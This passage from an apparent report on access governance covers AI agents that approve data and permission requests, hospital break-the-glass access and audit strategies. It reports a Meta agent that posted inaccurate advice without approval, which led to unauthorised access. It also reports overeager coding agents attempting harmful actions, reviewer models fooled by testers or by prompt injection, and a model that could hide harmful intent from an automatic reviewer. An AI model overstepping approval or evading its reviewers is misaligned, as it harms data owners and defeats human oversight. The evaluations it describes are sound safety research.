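After the swap, the policy still names the head of Engineering as the reviewer for designers, but that person never sees a request from a designer in Engineering. Nobody has to tell the head of Engineering about the change, and they might notice only that fewer requests arrive. ConductorOne recommends putting the most specific rules first, which helps. But a policy can have up to 16 rules besides the baseline, and it's easy to lose track of which ones overlap.

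A rule that sends requests to a person also needs a plan for when the software can't find that person, for example if the personnel records don't list a manager. ConductorOne lets the administrator name a fallback reviewer for such cases. The fallback also takes over when a rule names a group with more than 128 members, so the reviewer can change as a group grows. Another option, "account owner", almost always lets people approve their own access.

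These rules use facts that a company knows in advance, such as job titles and departments. They can't easily account for why someone needs a particular data table at a given moment.

### Two agents for one request

Meta's data warehouse stores the tables behind the company's analytics and machine learning. Engineers used to want data mostly from closely related teams, so access decisions were local. As people and AI systems began using data from across the company, getting access took longer and managing it became harder. In 2025, Meta described a system in which one agent helps the person who wants data and another helps the data's owner.

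The user's agent has three specialised parts. One looks for alternatives, such as an unrestricted table with similar data. Another arranges a limited preview, because people exploring data often need only a small fraction of a table. The third drafts permission requests and negotiates with the owner's agent. Meta had a human oversee these requests but expected the agents to become more autonomous.

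The owner's agent handles incoming requests by following a procedure the owner provides. It can also set up access rules for the owner's team in advance. The procedure may draw on past interactions as well as written rules, so the agent could repeat old mistakes, as software that learns from past approvals can.

Suppose a failed data pipeline wakes an engineer, Ravi, at midnight, and he tries to open a restricted table to find out what went wrong. (Meta uses a midnight pipeline failure as an example, but the details here are invented.) The request would go roughly like this:

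1. Ravi's agent checks whether an unrestricted table or a rewritten query would answer his question. If so, he needs no new access.
2. If not, the agent looks at his profile and recent activity, including code changes, tasks and incident reports, and infers that he is repairing the pipeline.
3. The owner's agent examines his query, the descriptions of the table and its columns, and the owner's procedure. A language model then makes a decision and writes down its reasons.
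4. Software with fixed risk rules checks that decision.
5. The system stores the decision and the steps that led to it.

If the agents approve a preview, Ravi can look at a small amount of data straight away. If he needs the whole table, his agent drafts a full permission request, and a person oversees what happens next. With the preview, the agents don't have to choose between giving him everything and making him wait until morning.

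Each employee also has a daily data budget, based on how much data they typically use. Meta calls this budget the first line of defence. If Ravi's budget were 10,000 rows a day, a wrong decision by the language model could expose at most 10,000 rows that day. But the budget resets daily, so if the model kept wrongly approving his requests, he could collect 50,000 rows in five days. Heavy users of data presumably have the largest budgets, so a wrong approval for one of them, or a break-in to their account, could expose more data.

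Because the agent infers Ravi's purpose, he doesn't have to write a justification in the middle of the night. But a dishonest employee who wanted to see a restricted table might be able to mislead the agent by creating a plausible task first. The budget and the risk rules help here because they don't depend on the agent's guess about why someone wants the data.

Meta tests the preview system every day on a set of historical requests, and data owners can review its decisions and give feedback. But Meta's post gives no accuracy figures, and it doesn't specify whether the test treats the decisions people made at the time as correct, even if some were mistakes.

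### Automatic approval where policy permits

A year later, a larger share of data requests came from software. When one of Meta's agents reaches a table it can't open, the whole session normally stops, and the user files a ticket and waits hours or days, according to *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026). People who face such delays look for a way around the official process.

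Meta's answer was AccessMate, a tool described in a talk of the same title (Mangtani, 2026). It triages requests, looks for a smaller grant that would be enough, and approves requests automatically where policy permits. Mangtani and colleagues also describe controls that, besides allowing or denying a query, can return only totals or blank out the sensitive parts.

In Ravi's case, an agent investigating the pipeline might need to know how many records are missing, and it could get that total without seeing any customer's record. Providing only a total is also safer when a language model makes the decision, because wrongly releasing a total does less harm than wrongly granting access to the whole table.

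An agent's requests carry its own identifier along with the user's. This lets Meta set narrower limits for the agent than for the person it works for, so an administrator's agent doesn't automatically get all of the administrator's access. The identifier should also help with log entries that name a person who didn't really make the decision, although Meta was still building end-to-end tracing of who did what. Meta also hadn't solved how to combine policies when one agent hands work to another.

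Mangtani and colleagues aim to reduce interruptions from hours or days to seconds or minutes. They report no measured results for speed or for how many automatic approvals were wrong.

### The wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported that an AI agent had triggered a major security alert at Meta. A software engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

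The advice was inaccurate, but the employee who had asked the question followed it. This gave some engineers access to systems they weren't authorised to see, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The systems contained sensitive company and user data, and the engineers had access for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, and a source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

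The agent posted without approval, and its answer was incorrect. An engineer, not the agent, changed people's access, knowing from a notice under the post that the advice came from a bot. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or done other checks.

That is fair, but the agent's unapproved post removed a chance to catch the mistake. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, she could have tested the advice before passing it on, though she might also have posted it unchanged. An approval gate on the access change would have been a better safeguard, because it would apply whether the bad idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old wiki page. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified contributing issues, so more than one safeguard may have been missing.

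The news reports don't connect this agent with the ones that handle data requests, so we can't judge the accuracy of those agents from this incident. The incident does show that limiting an agent's access rights isn't enough if the people who read its advice have broader ones. Labeling the advice as machine-generated won't necessarily make them check it either, which is consistent with research on automation bias.

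### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Coding agents write and run software, and they ask for permission to do things such as run a command or contact a website. Each request is a small access decision. The figures below come from programmers and paid testers, not from managers reviewing access, but they are useful because companies have replaced the human reviewer with a model on a large scale and published some of the results.

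Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which is 13 times the rejection rate for single permissions. Users can evidently be critical, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another way of doing the job, and most single commands are probably harmless.

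As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also created a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Such a rule has the same effect as putting "approve automatically" at the top of ConductorOne's list, because the request never reaches the human or automated reviewer further down.

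*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which approves everything automatically. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some cases involved both. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, its figures can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes damage.

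Approving without looking isn't always negligent, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. Such oversight works better for a program that someone can watch than for an access right that sits unused in an account for a year.

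### People and software judging the same commands

A 97 per cent approval rate could come from careful users approving harmless commands. To test this, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about.

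The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. "Auto mode", in which software decides on permissions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for auto mode alone. Adding the human check would have provided little extra protection and required many manual approvals.

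The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

These testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Because every planted command was dangerous, software that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

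Anthropic's earlier evaluation also measured wrong blocks. Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, without review. A fast filter instructed to block when in doubt sorts the rest, and a slower step reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Harmful actions by overeager agents wrongly allowed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
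| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step prevents about 800 needless interruptions per 10,000 ordinary actions but lets more harmful actions through. The 52 harmful actions came from real sessions, in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the software usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, and the software treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A previous approval of something similar could also mislead it, much as last quarter's approval of Dana's payroll access could mislead an agent in an access review.

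Anthropic's engineers wrote that, for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The later study suggests that few people check that carefully. But it tested average reviewers on routine prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and a model graded the harm.

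### What changes when a model replaces the user

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't, for example, contact arbitrary websites. To do anything beyond that, it needs approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes what happens when a second agent gives that approval in place of the user:

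1. Codex asks to cross the boundary of the sandbox.
2. The reviewing agent receives the exact request along with the user's messages and the relevant earlier actions and their results. It doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts but can't change anything.
3. It approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
4. If it denies the request, Codex has to find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. The software instructs it not to reach the same result by a workaround.
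5. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, the software stops the agent's current turn.

OpenAI describes the arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex has the same sandbox and needs approval for the same actions as before, but the swap moves some authority to the automatic reviewer.

| Power | User reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting what needs approval | Sandbox settings and rules | The same settings and rules |
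| Proposing an action | Codex | Codex |
| Approving or denying it | User | Reviewing agent, under a written policy |
| Overriding a denial | User | User can ask for one retry, which the agent reviews again |

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve another attempt at that specific action. The reviewing agent considers her approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial, so she no longer makes the final decision in this process. If a company writes its own section of the policy, that section takes precedence over the user's, and some of her authority passes to whoever writes it.

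Anyone designing an access campaign has to choose whether a manager can overrule an agent's refusal. If so, a manager in a hurry can defeat the control, but otherwise someone else needs to hear the manager's case when the agent is wrong.

Replacing the human reviewer with an automatic one doesn't affect actions inside the sandbox, which neither of them reviews. It also doesn't help if users have already written rules that let commands bypass review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

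### OpenAI's evidence for its reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Users therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

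Most of the saving in review work came from the sandbox, which had already removed 93 per cent of actions from the queue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. A company with too many access requests could likewise start by asking which ones need a decision at all. OpenAI similarly advises its users to fix the sandbox boundary first if too many mundane actions need review.

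The reviewing agent approved about 99 per cent of the requests it saw, slightly more than the 97 per cent that Claude Code's users approve. Because approval rates alone can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, OpenAI also tested the agent on artificial cases with known answers. It denied 90.3 per cent of the harmful actions that an overeager agent might take, such as transferring data the user hadn't meant to share. It also denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injection attacks, which use outside text to try to take control of an agent. The denial rate for these attacks fell to 90.2 per cent when OpenAI included two more kinds of damage, destructive deletion and data tampering, partly because the reviewing agent judged some of the cases not serious enough to block.

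OpenAI measured the approval rate on requests that users had approved in March 2026, but users may have approved some of those requests without reading them. The known-answer tests avoid this problem, but their cases are artificial and may be easier or harder than real ones.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests make people less safe, because tired users turn the sandbox off, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. They defend the reviewing agent partly by comparing it with these users. They also found that testers could mislead the agent into approving commands it shouldn't have, and they warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

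Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on its own and OpenAI's products. In July 2026, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the recent Claude models resisted 99.91 per cent of the attacks on average even without auto mode, so the automatic reviewer added little protection. The improvement was larger for OpenAI's system, where 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. However, full access also removes the sandbox, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reviewing agent. OpenAI has since released a new version, which could perform differently.

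### Limits that nobody wrote down

An independent test in November 2026 gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A reference answer for each task defined which items the agent was allowed to change. The researchers recorded what each agent tried to do and whether its automatic reviewer allowed it.

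| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions about as often as permitted ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These tasks provided no good evidence that the reviewers could distinguish the two.

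In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets. The reference answer allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had seen.

It's debatable whether a reviewer that misses such a rule has made an error, though the colleague would have lost the files either way. A person with the same information might have approved the same deletion, but Yang and colleagues didn't test any people.

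This helps explain why the results differ from Anthropic's 89 per cent. The commands planted in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous in themselves, whereas here an action could look ordinary and be wrong only because of who owned the file. Most excessive access is of the second kind. Dana's right to change salary records looks ordinary until you know that she no longer works in payroll.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which items the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. For the 132 actions that broke an unstated rule, the share wrongly approved fell from between 67 and 92 per cent to between 8 and 26 per cent. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. At Claude Code, for instance, wrong blocks fell from 42 to 2 per cent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because the reviewers didn't always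 give the same answer twice.)

A stronger model was no substitute for that sentence. With a more capable reviewer, Codex approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 when the original model judged them again. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and recognising what users want, because greater ability doesn't supply a rule that the model was never given. In Claude Code's reviewer, a stronger model cut the misses from ten to one, but it did so by refusing to answer every request that reached the second step, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

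Writing the limits down also changed the agents' behavior. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none tried anything out of scope. A company that uses agents for access decisions would probably gain more from recording who should have each right, and under what conditions, than from buying a better model. This is hard because companies rarely have an answer key like the one the researchers used.

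### When the software hands a decision back

Both products sometimes return control to the user. Claude Code's auto mode does so after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Under the rules listed at the start of this section, every request that the software can't settle goes to a person. All these designs rely on that person to make a good decision.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

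| | Person approves every action | Model approves or escalates | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The model in the middle column escalated all seven unrequested actions to every participant. The participants approved 46 per cent of them, so the final result was no better than when people reviewed everything themselves, though it took fewer prompts.

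People who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they were already in control, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to this group instead of at random.

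Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help. A user is entitled to accept help she didn't ask for, but a manager approving access on a company's behalf has less freedom, because the data usually belongs to someone else.

Even so, these participants blocked far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study. They saw plain descriptions of what each action would do, while the professional testers saw commands. They also had at most 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered. But a company that escalates a few well-explained requests is closer to the conditions under which people blocked more. It would still need to check whether its reviewers turn any of those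 requests down, because the software's escalation rate doesn't measure that.

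## Emergency access in hospitals and the checking of logged exceptions

Approval before access takes time, whether it comes from a manager or an automatic reviewer like OpenAI's. A doctor with an unconscious patient may not have that time, so most electronic record systems let clinicians open records that the normal rules would block. This is called "break the glass", after fire alarms kept behind a glass pane that anyone may break. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) lists the standard conditions: a true emergency, a compulsory justification, automatic logging and a later review.

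The clinician requests, approves and uses emergency access herself. Other people can only check it afterwards. By then, the hospital can discipline an employee who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis, but it can undo little of the harm to the patient's privacy.

Hospitals accept this because wrongly denying access can kill a patient. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis the availability of information comes before privacy. Norwegian guidance for the health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, permits authorised staff to grant themselves access if the organisation has procedures for it. The organisation must document the justification and follow up every use as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure.

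### From emergency to routine

Hospitals can realistically follow up every use of emergency access only if such uses are rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) cites figures from a Norwegian study, apparently the same one, in which about 45 per cent of users had granted themselves access and had opened about half of 100,000 patient records that way.

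These figures probably mean that the normal rules didn't cover a lot of ordinary work and people broke the glass to do their jobs, not that half the staff were snooping. But routine use makes snooping harder to detect, because a snooper's self-granted access looks like all the others in the log.

It also makes the later review impractical. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were uninformative. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated two scenarios in an invented hospital system, similarly concluded that a complete audit of such exceptions would be unfeasible at a large hospital, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

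If staff used break-the-glass (emergency) access just once for each of 50,000 records, and each check took three minutes, checking every use would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. Checking a random 2 per cent would take 50 hours. An employee who misused the system once would then have a 2 per cent chance of having that access checked, while someone who misused it 50 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one check (1 − 0.98 to the power of 50). The checker would still have to recognise the misuse from the reason the employee had typed.

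Better rules would help more than additional checkers. Rostad's thesis recommends fitting access to the process of care, using information the hospital already has about that process. If a ward's request for a specialist automatically gave that specialist access, she wouldn't have to break the glass, and the remaining exceptions would be more informative. Companies can also use exceptions to find bad rules, since a rule is probably wrong if 40 people need the same exception to it every quarter.

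*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a break-the-glass policy that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville announced in 2018 for a small group of patients, made up of celebrities and other "persons of interest". An employee who tries to open one of their records gets a pop-up and has to justify the access, knowing that someone may audit it. Limiting the policy to this group leaves fewer justifications to read, but the pop-up does not protect other patients, such as an employee's neighbour or former husband. Hospitals typically give staff broad access to those patients' records, so they have to look for misuse among millions of ordinary log entries.

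### Looking for a recorded reason

Requiring staff to type a reason for every access would burden them, and many of the reasons would be useless. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for an explanation in the hospital's own data instead. An explanation is a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the employee who opened the record.

| Dr. Dave opens a patient's record | Does this explain it? |
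|---|---|
| The patient had an appointment with him | Yes |
| The patient had an appointment with Dr. Mike, who works in his department | Yes |
| He had opened the same record before | Yes |
| The patient had an appointment with somebody else | No, because nothing connects Dave to it |

Each kind of chain is a template that can explain many accesses. An administrator can write templates by hand or choose from those that the software finds by searching for common chains. The method classifies each access as explained or unexplained. Fabbri and LeFevre avoided probabilities because people find them harder to interpret.

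The method was tested on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 employees opened the records of 124,000 patients some 4.5 million times. Four simple templates explained 90 per cent of the accesses, but mostly on the grounds that the same employee had opened the same record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained 11 per cent of first accesses, meaning the first time in the week's log that an employee opened a particular patient's record.

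The main problem was that an appointment names the doctor but not the nurse who works with her. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the log to infer who works together. If *n* people opened a patient's record, that patient adds 1/*n*² to the link between any two of them. A record opened by two people adds 1/4 to their link, while a record opened by ten adds only 1/100 to the link between each pair. An algorithm then groups staff who are strongly linked to each other. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another matched psychiatric care, including the medical students on rotation there that week.

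| Accesses tested | Explanations allowed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | Appointment, visit, document or earlier access | 90% |
| First accesses, whole week | Appointment, visit or document | 11% |
| All, seventh day | As in the first row, plus inferred groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Templates found by the software, using groups and extra data on tests, scans and medication | 73% |

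The 94 per cent is impressive, but at 4.5 million accesses a week, the remaining 6 per cent could still come to 270,000. Fabbri later founded a company to sell the method. In Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the company promised to filter out 95 to 99 per cent of accesses. At Michigan's volume, even filtering out 99 per cent would leave 45,000 a week.

People don't have to examine the unexplained accesses one at a time, because finding the missing data for one department can clear thousands of them at once. Anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with drips all over the hospital were among the departments with the most unexplained accesses. The data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient, so the likely explanation is a gap in the records rather than snooping. Adding data on tests, scans and medication raised the share of first accesses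 that direct links could explain from 13 to 34 per cent.

### Explained doesn't mean justified

An earlier access is a poor justification for a later one. If an employee snoops in a patient's record on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday, the software treats Monday's access as the explanation for Tuesday's. The 73 per cent figure for first accesses is therefore more useful for catching misuse than the 94 per cent figure for all accesses.

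Groups also cause the software to miss some improper access. Suppose a nurse's neighbour has an appointment with a doctor in her group, and she opens the neighbour's record out of curiosity. The software finds the appointment and the group, and counts the access as explained.

To test for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equally large fake one that paired employees and patients at random. With the broad groups they preferred, over 90 per cent of the accesses that the software explained were real. This is reassuring about random pairs, but real snoopers don't choose patients at random. According to Yan and colleagues, hospitals typically set alerts for staff who open the records of co-workers, neighbours, family members and VIPs. Some of these patients will have genuine links to the employee's department, which would make snooping harder to tell from work.

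The two approaches could complement each other, since alerts flag accesses that look suspicious and explanations clear those that have a recorded reason. A hospital with too few auditors could begin with the alerts that have no explanation, though it would still miss a nurse who opened a record out of curiosity but whose access could be explained by an appointment.

In access certification, the same kind of software could look for a chain linking an employee to an access right. The chain for Dana's payroll access might be that a payroll clerk is on sick leave, the absence record names Dana as cover, and covering for the clerk requires changing salary records. When the clerk returns, the chain breaks and the line goes to Dana's manager. This would work only where companies record such arrangements, and many exist only in emails or people's heads. An AI agent could search the emails too, but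 an informal message is weaker evidence than an absence record.

### How much checking deters misuse

Employees who expect checks may behave better even if nobody checks most of what they do. Vance, Lowry and Eggett, in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, found that making people feel accountable, including by making them aware of logging and audits, substantially reduced their intentions to break access rules. However, the study measured intentions stated in a survey, and people who are not tempted to read a record can easily say that they would not.

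*Audit Games* (2013) treats the problem as a game between two parties, such as a hospital and an employee. The hospital commits to an audit strategy, and the employee learns it and responds in the way that suits him best. The hospital can publish its strategy, because a good one still works when everybody knows it.

Suppose an employee gains 1 from reading a neighbour's record if nobody checks and loses 5 if somebody does. If the probability of a check is *a*, his expected gain is (1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 5, which is negative only if *a* is above one in six. A hospital that can check only 10 per cent of suspicious accesses therefore won't deter him.

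Yan and colleagues add a warning to this game. When an access triggers an alert, the software may display a warning that someone may investigate, and the user then chooses whether to proceed. In the example, the hospital could warn a random half of the users who trigger alerts, check 20 per cent of the accesses with a warning, and check none of the others. It would still check 10 per cent overall. But an employee who got the warning would expect to lose 0.2 by going ahead, so he would stop. The warnings would therefore stop half of the attempts, whereas none would stop without them. However, anyone who got no warning could snoop with no risk of a check.

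If the hospital warned everybody, the chance of a check after a warning would fall back to 10 per cent, and the employee would again go ahead. A break-the-glass pop-up that appears every time therefore deters employees no more than the audits that follow it do.

Warnings also deter people with good reasons for access, which Yan and colleagues count as a drawback. They ran their model on more than 10 million real accesses at Vanderbilt, which had triggered over 26,000 alerts, about one per 400 accesses. The auditor did better with warnings than without them. However, the attackers' behavior was calculated, so the results don't show how an actual nosy employee would react.

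### When flexible access beats approval

Companies also have emergencies, though they more often worry about missing business than about a patient dying. Zhao and Johnson (2010) propose in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* that employees be able to raise their own access when they need more. They call this escalation, although the decision stays with the employee.

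*A Longer Leash*, an article from Johnson's business school, Tuck, describes a system in which the employer gives each employee a base level of access and sets the audits and the penalties for abuse. Employees can go beyond the base level without waiting for approval, but may later have to answer for it. Zhao and Johnson use game theory to show that the right combination of audits and incentives makes it in employees' own interest to act as the firm would want. This combination can limit both excessive and insufficient access.

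The research grew out of a month Johnson spent studying a large investment bank. Tuck also cites a 2008 study of an investment bank that found 50 to 90 per cent of employees had more access than they should. If people can get extra access when they need it, they have less reason to hoard it beforehand.

Zhao and Johnson advise against using the method for a firm's most sensitive information. A rougher calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose employees request extra access 1,000 times a year, and five of those requests are dishonest.

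| Yearly cost | Approval first | Access first, 10% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and managers' time, at €50 per request | €50,000 | None |
| Audits, at €60 each | None | €6,000 |
| Five misuses, at €2,000 each | None | €10,000 |
| Total | €50,000 | €16,000 |

With these numbers, flexible access is much cheaper. If each misuse cost €20,000, flexible access would cost €106,000 in total, and approval would be the better choice. The two options cost the same when each misuse costs €8,800.

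The table favors approval because it assumes that managers stop all five dishonest requests. If they approve most requests without checking them and stop only one of the five, flexible access stays cheaper until a misuse costs €44,000. A company that requires approval should therefore find out how many dishonest requests its approvers turn down before concluding that approval is safer. The table also leaves out deterrence, which could make misuse rarer under either arrangement.

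Flexible access depends on penalties that matter to whoever raises the access. An AI agent has no bonus or career to lose. A company that lets an agent raise its own access would have to hold the agent's operator responsible or cut the agent's permissions after abuse. A hard limit on what agents can access is probably a better safeguard than the threat of penalties.

### What an exception record needs

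Exceptions in an access campaign last longer than a clinician's look at one patient's record. The cases that Baumer and colleagues list, such as covering for a colleague on leave or needing temporary access for training or a test, can last for weeks. If nobody ends them, they become ordinary excessive access, justified by a reason that no longer applies.

Suppose Dana's payroll access had been an exception from the start. A useful record would look like this:

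| Item | Entry | What it's for |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Dana, human resources; the payroll manager made the request | Separates the person with access from the person who wanted it |
| What | Change salary records in the payroll system | Stops the exception from covering everything payroll can do |
| Reason | Covering for a clerk on sick leave, with the number of the absence record | Gives a later checker something to look up |
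| Approver | The owner of the payroll data | Names who accepted the risk |
| Expiry | The clerk's return, or 30 days at the latest | Ends the access even if nobody remembers it |
| Later check | An internal auditor compares Dana's changes with the cover work, and records the result | Shows whether she used the access for the stated reason |

As with other access decisions, the record should also name any AI agent or preset rule that played a part. The expiry date should trigger more than a reminder to the manager, because Dana keeps access if the manager ignores it.

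The last row is the easiest to leave out, because the exception works without it. Norway's guidance requires follow-up for every self-granted access, but a company with thousands of exceptions may not be able to check them all. It could check every exception for its most sensitive systems and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, people would soon learn which systems nobody checks.

### Question marks in every field

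A record can have every required field filled in and still contain no useful information. In an interview, an access management specialist with eight years' experience who worked in-house at an insurance company described the reviewer, mentioned earlier, who typed question marks into every required field. The question marks passed the software's check for blank fields, and an auditor who only counted completed fields would have found nothing wrong.

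Rejecting question marks wouldn't solve this, because the same reviewer could type "needed for work". And if she didn't know what an access right allowed, question marks were the most honest answer the form would accept. A "don't know" button that passes the line to someone who does know would help her more than a stricter text field, provided that pressing it doesn't leave the access in place, as it does in Microsoft Entra.

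The ten experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on making decisions take more effort. Rated from −2 to +2, extra effort scored −1 for the difficulties of scale and frequency, since it adds work to lists that are already too long. It scored +1 for lack of knowledge, human error and exceptional cases, because having to think of a reason may make a reviewer reconsider. This suggests asking for reasons sparingly, for instance only when someone approves high-risk access, since a manager with 84 lines to review might write three proper reasons but is unlikely to write 84.

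It also helps to ask for a checkable fact. "Covering for a colleague" could be true of anybody, but software can use the number of an absence record to confirm that the colleague is away and that Dana is the named substitute. If the records don't match, the line can go to a person. This is Fabbri and LeFevre's method, made easier because the reviewer has already pointed to the link.

Language models make the checking more important. An AI agent asked to fill in the reason field could write "Dana requires continued access to support payroll operations" based only on her existing access. That gives an auditor no more information than the question marks did, and it is harder to spot. So the record should show whether a person or an agent wrote the reason and which documents it came from, and the later check should compare the reason with those documents.

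## Automatic removal at Netflix and mistaken lockouts at Microsoft

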